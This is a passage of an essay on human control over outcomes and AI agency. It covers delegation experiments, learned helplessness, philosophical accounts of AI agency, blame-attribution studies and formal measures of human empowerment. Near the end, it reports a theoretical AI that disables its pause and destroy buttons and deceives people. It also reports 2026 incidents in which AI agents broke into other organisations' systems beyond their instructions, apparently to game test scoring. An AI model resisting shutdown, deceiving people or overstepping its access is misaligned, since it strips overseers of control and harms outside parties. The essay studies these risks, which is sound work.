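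Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of their Swiss participants valued deciding for its own sake. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights: A Note on Team vs Individual Decision-Making*, Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated the experiment as part of a study with 210 participants. Their results for individuals did not differ significantly from the original on any measure. They also tested teams of two. Teams that communicated well put little or no extra value on deciding, while teams that argued valued it about twice as highly as individuals did. How much people value deciding therefore depends on circumstances, and they may value it most when they are already struggling to get their way.

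Ferreira and colleagues repeated the experiment in France and Japan to find out why people value making the decision. In some sessions they replaced the agent with a computer program that chose its effort at random. A principal who kept the decision from the program couldn't have been trying to escape another person's will, and in one version she had no other person to hold power over. People still paid to decide. The only motive that reached statistical significance was self-reliance, the wish to carry out one's own decision. An earlier experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel, with a different design, had instead found that people wanted independence from others, so it is less certain why people value deciding than that they do.

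Both players in these games choose a project and an effort level before they know whose choices will count. The principal therefore makes a choice even when she delegates, and she pays to have it take effect, which is the difference between versions A and B. Epictetus would say that she has paid for something that was never part of her agency. The experiments can't refute him, but they show that many people want their choices to take effect even when they have no financial reason to care.

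People don't always insist on deciding, though. In *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control* (Dykstra, Exley and colleagues, 2025), participants who had to think about a choice from a menu of investments became more willing to let someone else make it, even if they were experienced decision-makers. The manager might want the final say over referrals in general and still be glad to let the software handle the last forty at five o'clock.

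Recent work on AI systems finds a similar mixture. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) let the same people delegate decisions to an AI system and to a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI system. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that a general wish to decide for oneself may explain more of the reluctance than distrust of AI does. In a negotiation experiment reported in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people who preferred an AI adviser to one that would negotiate for them mostly said they wanted to keep "full control". The study didn't formally measure their sense of agency, and a negotiator could feel just as much in control even if the adviser shaped what she wanted.

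*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about handing everyday tasks to AI systems, suggests another reason to keep some tasks. People value taking part in certain activities apart from their results. In version E, where the system acts on correct predictions of her decisions, the manager might miss working out what is wrong with a patient even if every letter is right.

### What happens when people lose control

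Research on learned helplessness began with an accidental finding. *From helplessness to controllability* recounts that two graduate students gave dogs 64 trials in which a tone came with an electric shock. When the students later put these dogs in a box where they could escape a shock by jumping a low hurdle, most never learned to do it, though other dogs learned easily.

Martin Seligman and Steven Maier then tested whether the shocks or the lack of control caused the problem. Dogs in one group could turn off each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. A second group received shocks of the same length but could not control them, and a third group received none. In the later test, the dogs that had controlled the shocks escaped normally, while most of those that had been unable to control them did not. Since the first two groups had received the same shocks, the difference came from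 control. Seligman and Maier concluded that the helpless dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered.

In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman concluded that their original theory, that animals learn to be helpless, was backwards. Research on rats suggested that passivity is the brain's unlearned response to prolonged bad events, produced by a cluster of cells in the brainstem. Animals instead learn that they have control, which a region at the front of the brain detects before quieting those cells. When researchers shut down that region, rats that were able to stop electric shocks later behaved as if they had been unable to. Activating the region protected rats that couldn't stop the shocks from becoming passive later.

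In the revised theory, control still has a large effect, but having control is distinct from detecting it. Those rats could stop the shocks but got no lasting benefit. *Assessing the relationship between the human learned helplessness depression model and anhedonia* describes similar deficits in people after loud noises they couldn't stop or problems they couldn't solve. These were brief laboratory tasks, so they are weak evidence about how years of ineffective work would affect someone.

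In a 1976 experiment, Langer and Judith Rodin studied control in ordinary life at a Connecticut nursing home. The administrator told 47 residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves, offered them a plant to care for and let them choose a film night. He told 44 residents on another floor that the staff would take care of them, and the staff watered their plants. Three weeks later, 93 percent of the first group had improved by the researchers' overall measure, compared with 21 percent of the second. After 18 months, 15 percent of the first group had died, compared with 30 percent of the second.

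The deaths made the study famous, but there were only 7 in one group and 13 in the other. Rodin and Langer published a correction in 1978 because they had miscalculated the test of this difference. The difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The experiment compared two whole floors, so any other difference between them could have affected the results. It also gave residents encouragement, choices and something to look after all at once, so we can't tell which of these helped.

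In Richard Schulz's 1976 study of visits to nursing home residents, some residents decided when a student would visit and for how long, while others had no say but knew the times in advance. The two groups did about equally well, and both did better than residents whose visitors came unannounced. Knowing what would happen seems to have helped them as much as controlling it. In a later follow-up, both groups had declined after the visits stopped, which is a reason to be careful about giving people control that someone plans to take away.

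### The manager who feels fine

In version B, the manager's feelings depend mostly on whether she knows that the buttons don't work. If she doesn't know, she presses "reject", sees the rejection in the log, and has good reason to feel in control. If she finds out, she may feel helpless and stop reading the records carefully, since her opinion makes no difference. On the response-choice account, she would then have stopped exercising agency that she still had.

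In version C, she can see every letter follow her decision. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which tends to go to whoever controls the information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that an AI system that proposes a manager's options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority while she keeps the formal sign-off. Signing off would feel the same to her whether or not the system had acquired that authority.

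If a clinic asked its managers whether they felt in control, it could therefore get the same positive answers in versions A and C, and in B until someone noticed. Complaints would still be worth investigating, because people sometimes notice a dead button or a screen that keeps steering them toward one option. But a lack of complaints isn't evidence that the buttons work or that the records are complete, so the clinic has to check those directly.

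## Whether AI systems are agents under either definition

The clinic's manager is an agent even when her buttons don't work, because she can do other things. It is less clear whether the system that proposes the referrals is also an agent. AI researchers often call such systems agents without implying that they have experiences or could deserve blame. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) describes a tension between this usage and the philosophical one.

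### Changing what an action does

On an outcome-based definition, a system is an agent if it steers the world towards a goal. It is hard to say how steering differs from merely having effects. A river waters the fields beside it, but it would flow the same way if its water killed the crops. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal definition that captures this difference. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (the rule by which it picks an action in each situation) if its actions influenced the world differently.

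MacDermott, Fox and colleagues illustrate the idea with Mr Jones, who can turn his sprinkler on or leave it off. They draw an arrow from the sprinkler to the grass, because watering makes the grass greener. The sprinkler and the grass each have a mechanism, which is the rule that determines their state. The sprinkler's mechanism is Jones's watering policy, and the grass's is how it responds to water. If someone replaces the lawn with grass that needs less water and Jones then waters less, there is also an arrow from the grass's mechanism to his policy, which is the sign of an agent. The test requires that Jones can find out about the new grass. Otherwise, he might water as usual only because he doesn't know the grass has changed.

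The test for outcome control in the clinic works in the opposite direction, by changing the manager's decision to see whether the letter changes. Jones also needs that kind of influence to have agency. MacDermott and colleagues say that if his sprinkler broke, he would have no agency in a model containing only the sprinkler and the grass, though he might still be able to walk around his garden.

A thermostat does badly on the causal test. If someone connects it to a cooler instead of a heater, it will keep switching the cooler on in a cold room. If an engineer then fixes the wiring, the engineer has adapted, not the thermostat. MacDermott and colleagues still put the thermostat on their scale of agency, below a fish, because they think agency comes in degrees.

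Whether a chess program adapts depends on whether we count its training as part of it. Suppose that, under a new rule, a player who castles loses a rook. A finished program that hasn't been given the new rule will go on castling. But AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and if its developers trained it again under the new rule, it would presumably learn to castle less.

A current AI agent can adapt without retraining because it observes the results of its actions as it works. If the surgeon's email address stopped working, a simple script would keep sending letters to it, but an AI agent could read the error message and use the surgeon's booking page instead. The agent therefore passes the causal test more clearly than the other two, at least for changes it can detect. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts, and to how many kinds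 of change.

MacDermott and colleagues require only that the system act as if it had preferences, so passing the test doesn't show that the system's goal is its own or that it has any inner life.

### List on free will, and Floridi on agency without intelligence

The philosopher Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets a more demanding test. He says that a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

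- Intentional agency: it can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

List's example of causal control is raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. He wouldn't have raised it without intending to vote "yes", and he would raise it again if he had the same intention in similar circumstances. An AI system has causal control if its goals and representations of the world sometimes explain its actions better than its low-level computations do.

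Alternative possibilities seem harder for a computer to have, since the exact state of its circuits may determine what it does next. List replies that a description in terms of beliefs and goals fits many exact states of the circuits, and these can lead to different actions, so more than one action is possible at that level of description. Someone could object that these alternatives exist only because the description leaves out the details that determine the action. But the same may be true of people, and List points out that economists and courts explain what people do by assuming that they had options.

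List concludes that an AI system has free will in a practically useful sense if viewing it as an agent that chooses and controls its actions explains its behaviour better than not doing so. He thinks this idea is much less far-fetched than people might expect. He excludes thermostats and chess computers because their behaviour has a simpler explanation, which for chess would be a fixed rule that assigns a move to every position on the board. A simpler explanation works for the thermostat, but nobody could write out the rule for a strong chess program without mentioning what makes a move good. List concedes in a footnote that a rule defined this way may still leave choice in the explanation.

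Another objection is that AI systems act only when someone prompts them. Sven Nyholm argues that we should therefore see their agency as a collaboration with the people who start and supervise them. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance.

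List thinks that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will, and that moral responsibility requires the capacity for moral thought as well as free will. An AI system could therefore meet all three of his conditions for free will but lack the capacity for moral thought, in which case it could not deserve blame.

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, credits AI systems with agency but not intelligence. He thinks they solve problems and shape outcomes "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning", according to the Moritz College of Law's lecture announcement *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*. This view is close to a pure outcome-control account. On the response-choice account, a system that fitted Floridi's description would not be an agent, even though it affected outcomes.

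List and Floridi agree that AI systems can act in some sense, so part of their disagreement is about words. They also disagree about what goes on inside the systems, which researchers can investigate. List cites a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models had learned internal representations of place and time that stayed stable when the prompts varied. This is some evidence against the claim that the models understand nothing, but it doesn't show that they have intentions, since an atlas represents where cities are without having any.

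Wong (2025) objects that much of the literature, including Floridi's work, assumes that artificial systems can act. List at least says what would count as evidence that they can, though a critic could reply that an explanation of a system can be useful without being literally true.

### What assent would require of a machine

For the Stoics, a person can have an impression without accepting it. A machine capable of assent would likewise need a stage at which it represents a claim and then accepts or rejects it. Some language models write out reasoning before they answer, and this can look like assent. The clinic's system might draft a referral to the surgeon, read the physiotherapist's note that the patient is improving, and withdraw the draft. This could be assent only if the note caused the withdrawal. To check, the clinic could remove the note, or replace it with an irrelevant one, and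 see whether the system still withdraws the draft.

The philosopher Leonard Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, includes acting for reasons in his account of agency. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. Its beliefs must respond to new evidence and be able to combine with different goals. The requirement to reflect is close to Epictetus's claim that reason is special because it can examine itself. Dung leaves open whether a system could act for reasons without these abilities.

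A machine can more easily respond to reasons in the way that guidance control requires. If the system stops proposing surgery when patients refuse it, it recognises at least one of the right reasons. It would take many more cases to establish whether the system recognises moral reasons in an understandable pattern.

Ownership is the hardest requirement for an AI system to meet. Having a designer needn't rule it out, since Fischer accepts that Ernie is responsible even though a goddess planned his life. But developers can retrain a system whenever they dislike its responses, which makes them more like the neuroscientists who manipulate Plum than like the goddess. Fischer and Ravizza also require an agent to take responsibility for itself. If a system produces sentences that accept praise and blame because its developers trained it to, those sentences are weak evidence that it has taken responsibility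 for itself.

### Large effects and borrowed goals

A single verdict on whether a system is an agent hides these differences. Dung instead gives each system a profile on five dimensions:

- goal-directedness, which is seeking certain states and maintaining them despite disturbances;
- autonomy in the machine sense, which is starting its own activity and learning rather than relying on built-in knowledge;
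- efficacy, which is affecting the world without someone else's help;
- planning, which includes taking steps that are useful only for what they make possible later;
- intentionality, which is acting for reasons.

Goal-directedness is the basic dimension of agency for Dung. A robot that moved at random might affect the world without help, but Dung wouldn't count it as an agent. He counts a chess engine as minimally goal-directed because attributing goals to it, such as capturing the queen, helps to predict its moves. A language model with no tools has goals in this minimal sense but no efficacy, because it only produces text that a person has to act on. Tools give it efficacy, but they don't by themselves enable it to reflect on its reasons.

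People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have nearly the opposite profile. Dung rates them low on efficacy and high on everything else. He accepts that their agency is diminished, which Epictetus would deny. Still, the profile shows that they can judge and choose even though they have lost the power to act on the world.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, use seven capacities:

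- representing the environment, oneself and the available actions;
- pursuing goals;
- estimating the value of each action;
- deciding on that basis;
- planning and monitoring progress;
- learning when results differ from expectations;
- doing all this more or less without outside control.

They give low profiles to a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on a reef to settle, and to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. Both still differ from a grain of sand in a current, whose movement may look similar but isn't organised around any task.

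None of the seven capacities requires a system to choose its own ultimate goals. Chai and Railton observe that people mostly set the goals of current AI systems, which are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. In their example, an AI agent asked to buy a cinema ticket may check showtimes, read reviews and consider what the user liked before without further instructions, but it didn't choose the goal of seeing a film.

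People don't invent all their goals either. The clinic gives the manager the job of getting patients to the right specialist. But she can ask whether the job is worth doing, and she can object to an order or resign because she judges that something is wrong. An AI system may refuse requests too, but a refusal alone doesn't show that it has judged the goal, since training could produce the same refusal without that judgement. A system can therefore have a high degree of agency under the outcome-control account but little or none under the response-choice account.

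A system that chooses only its sub-goals can still have considerable power over people. Chai and Railton warn that an AI agent might plan to avoid human intervention because an interruption would stop it from reaching the goal it was given. AI agents have already exceeded their instructions, so a system given a harmless goal may still pursue it in harmful ways.

### Who answers for the means

Suppose a clinic's director tells an AI agent to shorten the waiting list for physiotherapy, and the agent does so by referring patients who don't need surgery to surgeons. Under the causal definition, the agent chose this method, not the director. But by List's standard, the agent can't bear moral responsibility unless it is also capable of moral thought.

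Chai and Railton think that, for now, the producers or users of AI systems are responsible for what those systems do. They find this harder to maintain when an autonomous vehicle passes every safety standard and still crashes, though the person on board took due care. One possibility they raise is to hold AI agents accountable somewhat as the law holds corporations accountable, for example by restricting their resources when they cause harm. That might change how a system behaves, but it wouldn't compensate the patient. The director also made a choice when he set a goal without ruling out bad ways of reaching it, and the clinic can judge him for that.

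*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies of how people assign responsibility in such cases. Participants in the UK and the US read a story in which a person and an AI system contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They rated each one's causal role and blame from 0 to 100, along with how well each could have foreseen the result and how likely the result would have been without each.

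In the first study, a user asked the AI system to make money, and the system chose hacking as the means. The 50 participants gave the AI system an average causal rating of 80.4 and the user 42.2. The average blame ratings were 78.4 for the system and 45 for the user. The second study varied who chose the goal and the means, with just over 50 people reading each version.

| Who chose what | Causal rating: AI system | Causal rating: user | Blame: AI system | Blame: user |
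|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and means | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chose goal, AI system chose means | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI system chose goal and means | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Letting the AI system choose the means made a large difference to the causal ratings, but letting it choose the goal as well had no significant further effect. Participants seem to have cared most about who decided to hack the accounts, which matters under both definitions of agency. Probably few of them were asking whether the AI system's goals were its own.

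Participants also rated people as more of a cause than AI systems. In the third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. When an AI system asked for money and a person decided to get it by hacking, the person's average causal rating was above 92, compared with 79.5 for an AI system that made the same decision. When one gave an explicit order to hack and the other obeyed, participants rated the person as more of a cause, whether the person gave the order or obeyed it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI system as less able to depart from its instructions.

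The fourth study added the company that developed the AI system. In one version, the developer ignored warnings from its safety tests, and in another it ran no safety tests. Participants gave the developer a large causal role in both. Adding the developer lowered participants' ratings of the user, especially when the AI system had chosen the means, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI system.

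In the fifth study, the story split the AI system into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, this split lowered the user's causal rating to 25, about half the rating when the story described a single system.

These results come from variations on one fictional crime, and they show how people assign responsibility, not how they should. They still suggest a risk for the clinic. A director who gives an AI agent a vague goal may be blamed less than one who specifies the harmful method, even if both could have prevented the harm. The clinic could reduce that risk by deciding in advance who is responsible for the system's goals, for the limits on how it pursues them, and for checking what it does.

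## Measuring human power over outcomes, and how AI could reduce it

A clinic can decide in advance who is responsible for its referral system and still not know how much its manager can change. Shepherd's success rates measure the manager's control over one goal at a time. Some AI researchers have tried to measure the whole range of outcomes a person could bring about, partly so that they can design AI systems that protect it.

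### Empowerment as channel capacity

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for something that almost any organism would benefit from having more of. They thought that sugar helps a bacterium, status helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person because each opens up options. Counting the available actions is a poor measure of these options, because different actions can have the same result, and the result of an action can vary from day to day.

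They therefore turned to information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. They treat an agent's actions as a message that it sends into the world, and its later sensor readings as the message that comes back. If the readings depend heavily on the actions, someone who saw only the readings could work out a lot about what the agent had done. Mutual information measures how much, in bits, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Empowerment is the most mutual information the agent could produce by any way of choosing its actions, which engineers call the capacity of the channel. For a sequence of *n* actions:

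*E* = max *I*(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ; *S*ₙ)

Here *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the actions, *S*ₙ is the sensor reading that follows them, *I* is mutual information, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions. When each action has only one possible result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. Two results give 1 bit, four give 2 bits, and a single unavoidable result gives 0.

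Klyubin's agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) describes Capdepuy's later extension of the measure to agents that adjust to what they observe along the way. Both versions measure what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

In version A of the clinic case, the manager's two buttons lead to two different results, so she has 1 bit. In version B, the letter goes out whichever button she presses, but her press still adds a line to the log. She has 1 bit if she can see the log, because she can then tell the two results apart, and 0 bits if she can't. Klyubin and colleagues count only effects that the agent perceives. They point out that a person can make a particular neuron in her own brain fire, but this adds nothing to her empowerment if she never perceives the result. By the same rule, the letter itself wouldn't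 count even in version A if the manager never learned what had happened to it.

Later researchers often replace the sensor readings with states of the world, so the letter counts whether or not she hears about it. But the log still counts, even though only the letter matters, because the measure doesn't account for importance.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case in which maximising a person's empowerment goes badly wrong. An assistant can give her one of two interfaces for three steps. With the first, she can flip one of seven switches or none at each step, but the switches affect nothing she could want. This allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the second, the switches don't work, but she can reach any one of four goals at any of the three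 steps. Counting the history in which she reaches none, this allows only 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would therefore choose the first interface, which leaves every goal out of reach.

A different problem arises if someone swaps the wires behind the manager's buttons, so that "approve" withholds the letter and "reject" sends it. Whether the letter goes out still depends completely on which button she presses, so her empowerment is still 1 bit. But until she notices the swap, she will get the opposite of what she wants every time.

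### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from goals instead. Partly inspired by Sen's work on capabilities, they build up in steps a quantity that an AI system could itself try to keep high.

The system begins with a list of goals a person might have. A goal is a condition the world could meet, such as a letter having been sent. The system doesn't try to find out which goal she has, since people's goals change and are hard to infer. For each goal on the list, it estimates how likely she would be to achieve it if she pursued it. The estimate depends on a model of how people behave, including their mistakes and what they expect of others. The calculation gives less weight to goals that take longer to reach.

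The system then combines these probabilities into the person's individual power:

individual power = log₂(*C*₁² + *C*₂² + … )

Each *C* is the probability of attaining one goal, discounted for delay. Heitzig and Potham derive the general form from several requirements. One is that adding an unreachable goal doesn't change the measured power. Another is that reliability counts, so someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. This second requirement means the exponent must be above 1, but it need not be 2.

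Heitzig and Potham suggest an exponent of 2 because it makes the scale symmetric. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A person who can bring about any of them for certain has 2 bits of power. If one outcome will happen whatever she does, she has 0 bits, and neither she nor chance affects the outcome. If all four are equally likely whatever she does, chance alone determines the outcome, and they think her power should then be as far below zero as full control is above it. An exponent of 2 gives exactly −2 bits. Someone who doubts that a lottery leaves a person with less power than a fixed result needn't accept this reasoning.

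The paper's measure falls quickly as a person becomes less certain to attain her goals. These examples are not from the paper, but they use its formula without the discount for delay. If she can attain each of four goals with certainty, she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If she can attain each with probability 0.9, the squared probabilities sum to 3.24, and she has about 1.7 bits. At probability 0.5, they sum to 1, and she has 0 bits.

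A person who can pick any of four goals and get it half the time has real influence, because by chance alone she would get it only a quarter of the time. If her failures are spread evenly over the other three outcomes, her empowerment in Klyubin's sense is about 0.2 bits. Oddly, Heitzig and Potham's measure gives her the same score as someone who gets the same result whatever she does, because it lowers her score for unreliability as well as raising it for influence.

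### The clinic in bits

The same arithmetic applies to the clinic, where the only two goals are "sent" and "not sent." We have to judge whether each is attained at the end of the day, when the letter has either gone or can no longer go. Otherwise "not sent" would count as attained in the morning, before anyone had done anything.

| Situation | Chance of "sent" if she wants it | Chance of "not sent" if she wants it | Individual power |
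|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| "Reject" works nine times in ten | 1 | 0.9 | about 0.86 bits |
| Version B | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Software sends letters at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 bit |
| Version C | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Version D | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |

The log no longer raises version B's score, because neither goal is about the log. If the buttons were swapped, both goals would have a probability of 0 until she noticed, which is also right. This measure captures power over the letter much better than channel capacity does.

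However, the formula gives version C the same score as version A. The system has arranged the evidence so that she wants the letter to go, but pressing "reject" would still have stopped it if she had wanted that. The score depends only on what would follow from each goal she might have, so it doesn't reflect how she came to have the one she does.

A defender could reply that the list of goals is too short and should include the patient seeing whichever specialist his condition calls for. In version A, the manager reads the whole record and usually achieves this goal. In version C, the system hides the note about his improvement, so she will often fail even when she tries hard, and her power over that outcome falls. This reply works when the system keeps facts from her. It doesn't work if the system has changed what she values, for instance by teaching her over several months to care more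 about quick referrals than about avoiding needless operations. She could then still attain any goal on the list, including the ones she no longer cares about.

In version E, where the system sends letters by correctly predicting her decisions, she gets 0 bits for today's letter, although Sen would credit her with effective power. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person's goals affect the world only through what she does, and she does nothing about today's letter. If her past decisions were the same but she wanted the opposite result today, the letter wouldn't change. Giving the system an instruction would count, because that is something she does.

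### From one person to everyone

An AI system that increased one person's power might reduce other people's. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment measurably reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56 percent of computer-generated environments.

Heitzig and Potham therefore combine everyone's individual power in a way that gives most weight to the people with least. Each person adds a term to a sum, and the term shrinks quickly as her power grows. The total for the group is

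group power = −log₂(2^(−ξ*I*₁) + 2^(−ξ*I*₂) + … )

where each *I* is one person's power, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets how strongly the measure objects to inequality. If ξ is 2 and four people have 1 bit each, each adds a quarter, and the sum is 1. If one of them falls to 0 bits, her term alone is 1. The sum is then above 1 however powerful the other three become, so the group's power has gone down. No gain to three people can make up for taking away a fourth person's last yes-or-no choice.

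Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this rule may look extreme. It would forbid a clinic from taking the last say over a single letter away from one such manager, even to give three others much more discretion. They defend the rule by comparing it to minimal individual rights, which people also don't usually trade away for other people's benefit.

The remaining steps combine group power over time and over uncertain futures, again with extra weight on the bad cases. The system then tends to choose actions that keep this long-term total high. It doesn't always choose the action with the highest total, because Heitzig and Potham expect any such measure to leave out something important, and a system that maximized the measure would be more likely to sacrifice whatever was left out.

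### What such a system would do

Heitzig and Potham use small mathematical examples to derive how a system with this aim would behave, often contrasting it with one that maximised channel capacity. A capacity maximiser would offer people as many options as possible, while theirs would keep the list short enough that people could still pick what they wanted, because a person who makes mistakes attains each goal less often when the list is long. Their system would also ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. In their example, a person gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time, and the system asks her once more before acting. It would also commit in advance to responding to orders in a known way, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

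The system's behavior around off switches is less reassuring. In another example, a person can attain more with the system's help than without it, and she has one button that pauses the system and another that destroys it. The system usually leaves the pause button working, since having the button is itself a kind of power, but it usually disables the destroy button, because pressing it would end the system's help for good. If she is likely enough to press "pause", the system disables that button too, even though it is designed to protect people's power. For example, if she has 100 bits of power when the system is running and 90 when it isn't, it disables the pause button once the chance of her pressing it exceeds about 1 in 11. The result assumes that the system's help makes people more powerful, but people may want to pause it because they doubt that.

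Heitzig and Potham also expect such a system to deceive people sometimes. Two people might be able to attain more of their goals by cooperating, but be willing to do so only if each wrongly believed the other was certain to cooperate. The system might then encourage those false beliefs. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a penalty for such beliefs could discourage this, but they say it isn't clear whether effects like these, which occur only when they raise total power, should count as undesirable. On the response-choice account, this deception should count as undesirable because the system has interfered with how two people judge their situation.

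This work is theoretical. The paper contains proofs and a few numerical examples, but it leaves tests with real AI systems or people to later work and calls for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, used simulations of 1,000 small random environments to compare three quantities: a bound that rises with individual power, channel capacity, and how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. The third quantity agreed with channel capacity on the best situation for the person 58 percent of the time, and with the bound 42 percent of the time. The researchers don't claim that individual power, channel capacity or the third quantity would be a safe aim for an AI system on its own, and they warn that a system maximising individual power could game the choice of which goals to count.

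### Systems that do what people ask

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI system that does what people want, but doesn't measure their power, would not protect that power. They call a system intent-aligned if it chooses the action it expects a person to approve of, given what she intends.

Their argument starts from the fact that people's intentions change, partly because of a system's recommendations. Simple, predictable wishes are easier to satisfy than complicated ones, so a system that gets better at winning approval will tend, they think, to make people's wishes simpler and their options fewer. People may not object, because they can feel in control while their real influence shrinks. This can happen without the system lying, disobeying or seeking power for itself.

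They illustrate this with a simulation in which a person repeatedly chooses among four options that are equally good in the long run. In the first version, random outside influences raise and lower the value she places on each option, and over 10,000 choices she keeps picking all four about equally often. In the second version, an AI system recommends whichever option it estimates she values most, and each recommendation slightly raises that option's value to her. This push is only one two-hundredth the size of the random influences, yet she ends up choosing a single option almost all the time. This happens because the system's pushes increasingly favour the same option, while the random ones mostly cancel out.

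When the simulated system used only her initial values, without updating them, the options still narrowed, but more slowly. When Mitelut and colleagues put a hard limit on how far the system could lower an option's value, the options remained, a result they call trivial.

The simulation shows that a very small influence can have a large effect if it persists and reinforces itself. The simulation assumes this influence, so it doesn't show that real AI systems have it. It also doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that intent-aligned systems will converge on reducing human agency by design. A system that tries only to satisfy the current request gains nothing by making later requests simpler. It might narrow someone's options by accident, as in the simulation, but we would need experiments with people to find out how often that happens.

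Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems should protect agency as a separate aim, alongside doing what people ask. They define agency as having valuable goals available in the future. The system would estimate how much each goal would contribute to a person's well-being and how able she is to achieve it, then add these values up. It would also apply an extra penalty whenever an action made a goal less valuable or harder to reach, so that a large gain on one goal couldn't easily offset a loss on another.

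Both proposals protect a range of goals, not just the one a person currently has, so a system can't improve its score by getting her to want less. That answers the objection about the fox and the grapes. But Mitelut and colleagues count only goals that are good for people, and they think AI systems will increasingly have to judge which goals those are. They allow in a footnote that systems that chose people's goals for them might be safer than systems that pursued the goals people chose. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids this paternalism by counting every goal on its list equally, but then a person's power to ruin her health counts the same as her power to look after it.

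### When delegating adds to a person's power

The obvious reply to Mitelut and colleagues is that people delegate to get more done. Someone who can't write software can ask an AI agent for a program and have it by the afternoon. If the manager tells an agent to phone every surgeon's office until it finds an early appointment, her patients are more likely to be seen this month than if she made the calls herself between other tasks. In Sen's terms, she has less direct control but more effective power. Heitzig and Potham likewise assume that their imaginary person has more power when the system is running.

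This reply is right about many cases. If the manager could attain each of four goals half the time alone and nine times in ten with the agent's help, her gain under the formula is about 1.7 bits. If we counted this as a loss of agency only because someone else made the phone calls, we would also have to say that employing a secretary reduces a person's agency.

But the 1.7 bits belong to the manager and the agent together. If the supplier withdraws the agent, she is back at 0 bits, or lower if she has forgotten whom to call. Pettit would say that she has the extra power only as long as the supplier allows it. As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system plan as if it might fail or turn harmful at any time. Its planning would then favor actions that keep people able to manage without it, though presumably with some loss of convenience today.

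The reply also assumes that the agent will do what she asks and nothing else. Several incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that developers can't yet assume this. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to find out how the test scored them. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

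Nobody had steered these developers' judgement about whether to run the tests. They chose the tasks and gave the instructions, and the agents then did things the developers had not authorised. Version B is only a rough parallel, because the manager's decision there has no effect on the letter, whereas these instructions had effects well beyond what anyone intended. The developers also kept some control, since OpenAI could still contain its agents. But the ability to stop an agent gives people power over an outcome only if they learn in time that they need to use it, and OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

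### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) that people could also lose power over outcomes without any AI system exceeding its instructions. They think large institutions serve people's interests partly because people vote, buy and protest, and partly because the institutions have needed people in order to function. If AI systems could do most of what people now do for these institutions, the second reason would weaken, and voting and buying might then lose much of their force too.

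They apply this to the economy, culture and the state. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages, so much of what the economy produces is for them. If AI systems did nearly all the work, most people would have little to sell, and production could serve the wishes of whoever controlled the systems, or whatever made the systems more profitable to run. In culture, people have so far created the stories and ideas, and those ideas have needed human minds to spread. AI systems can already write, recommend and converse, so ideas might start to spread because they suit those systems or the firms that run them, even if the ideas are bad for people.

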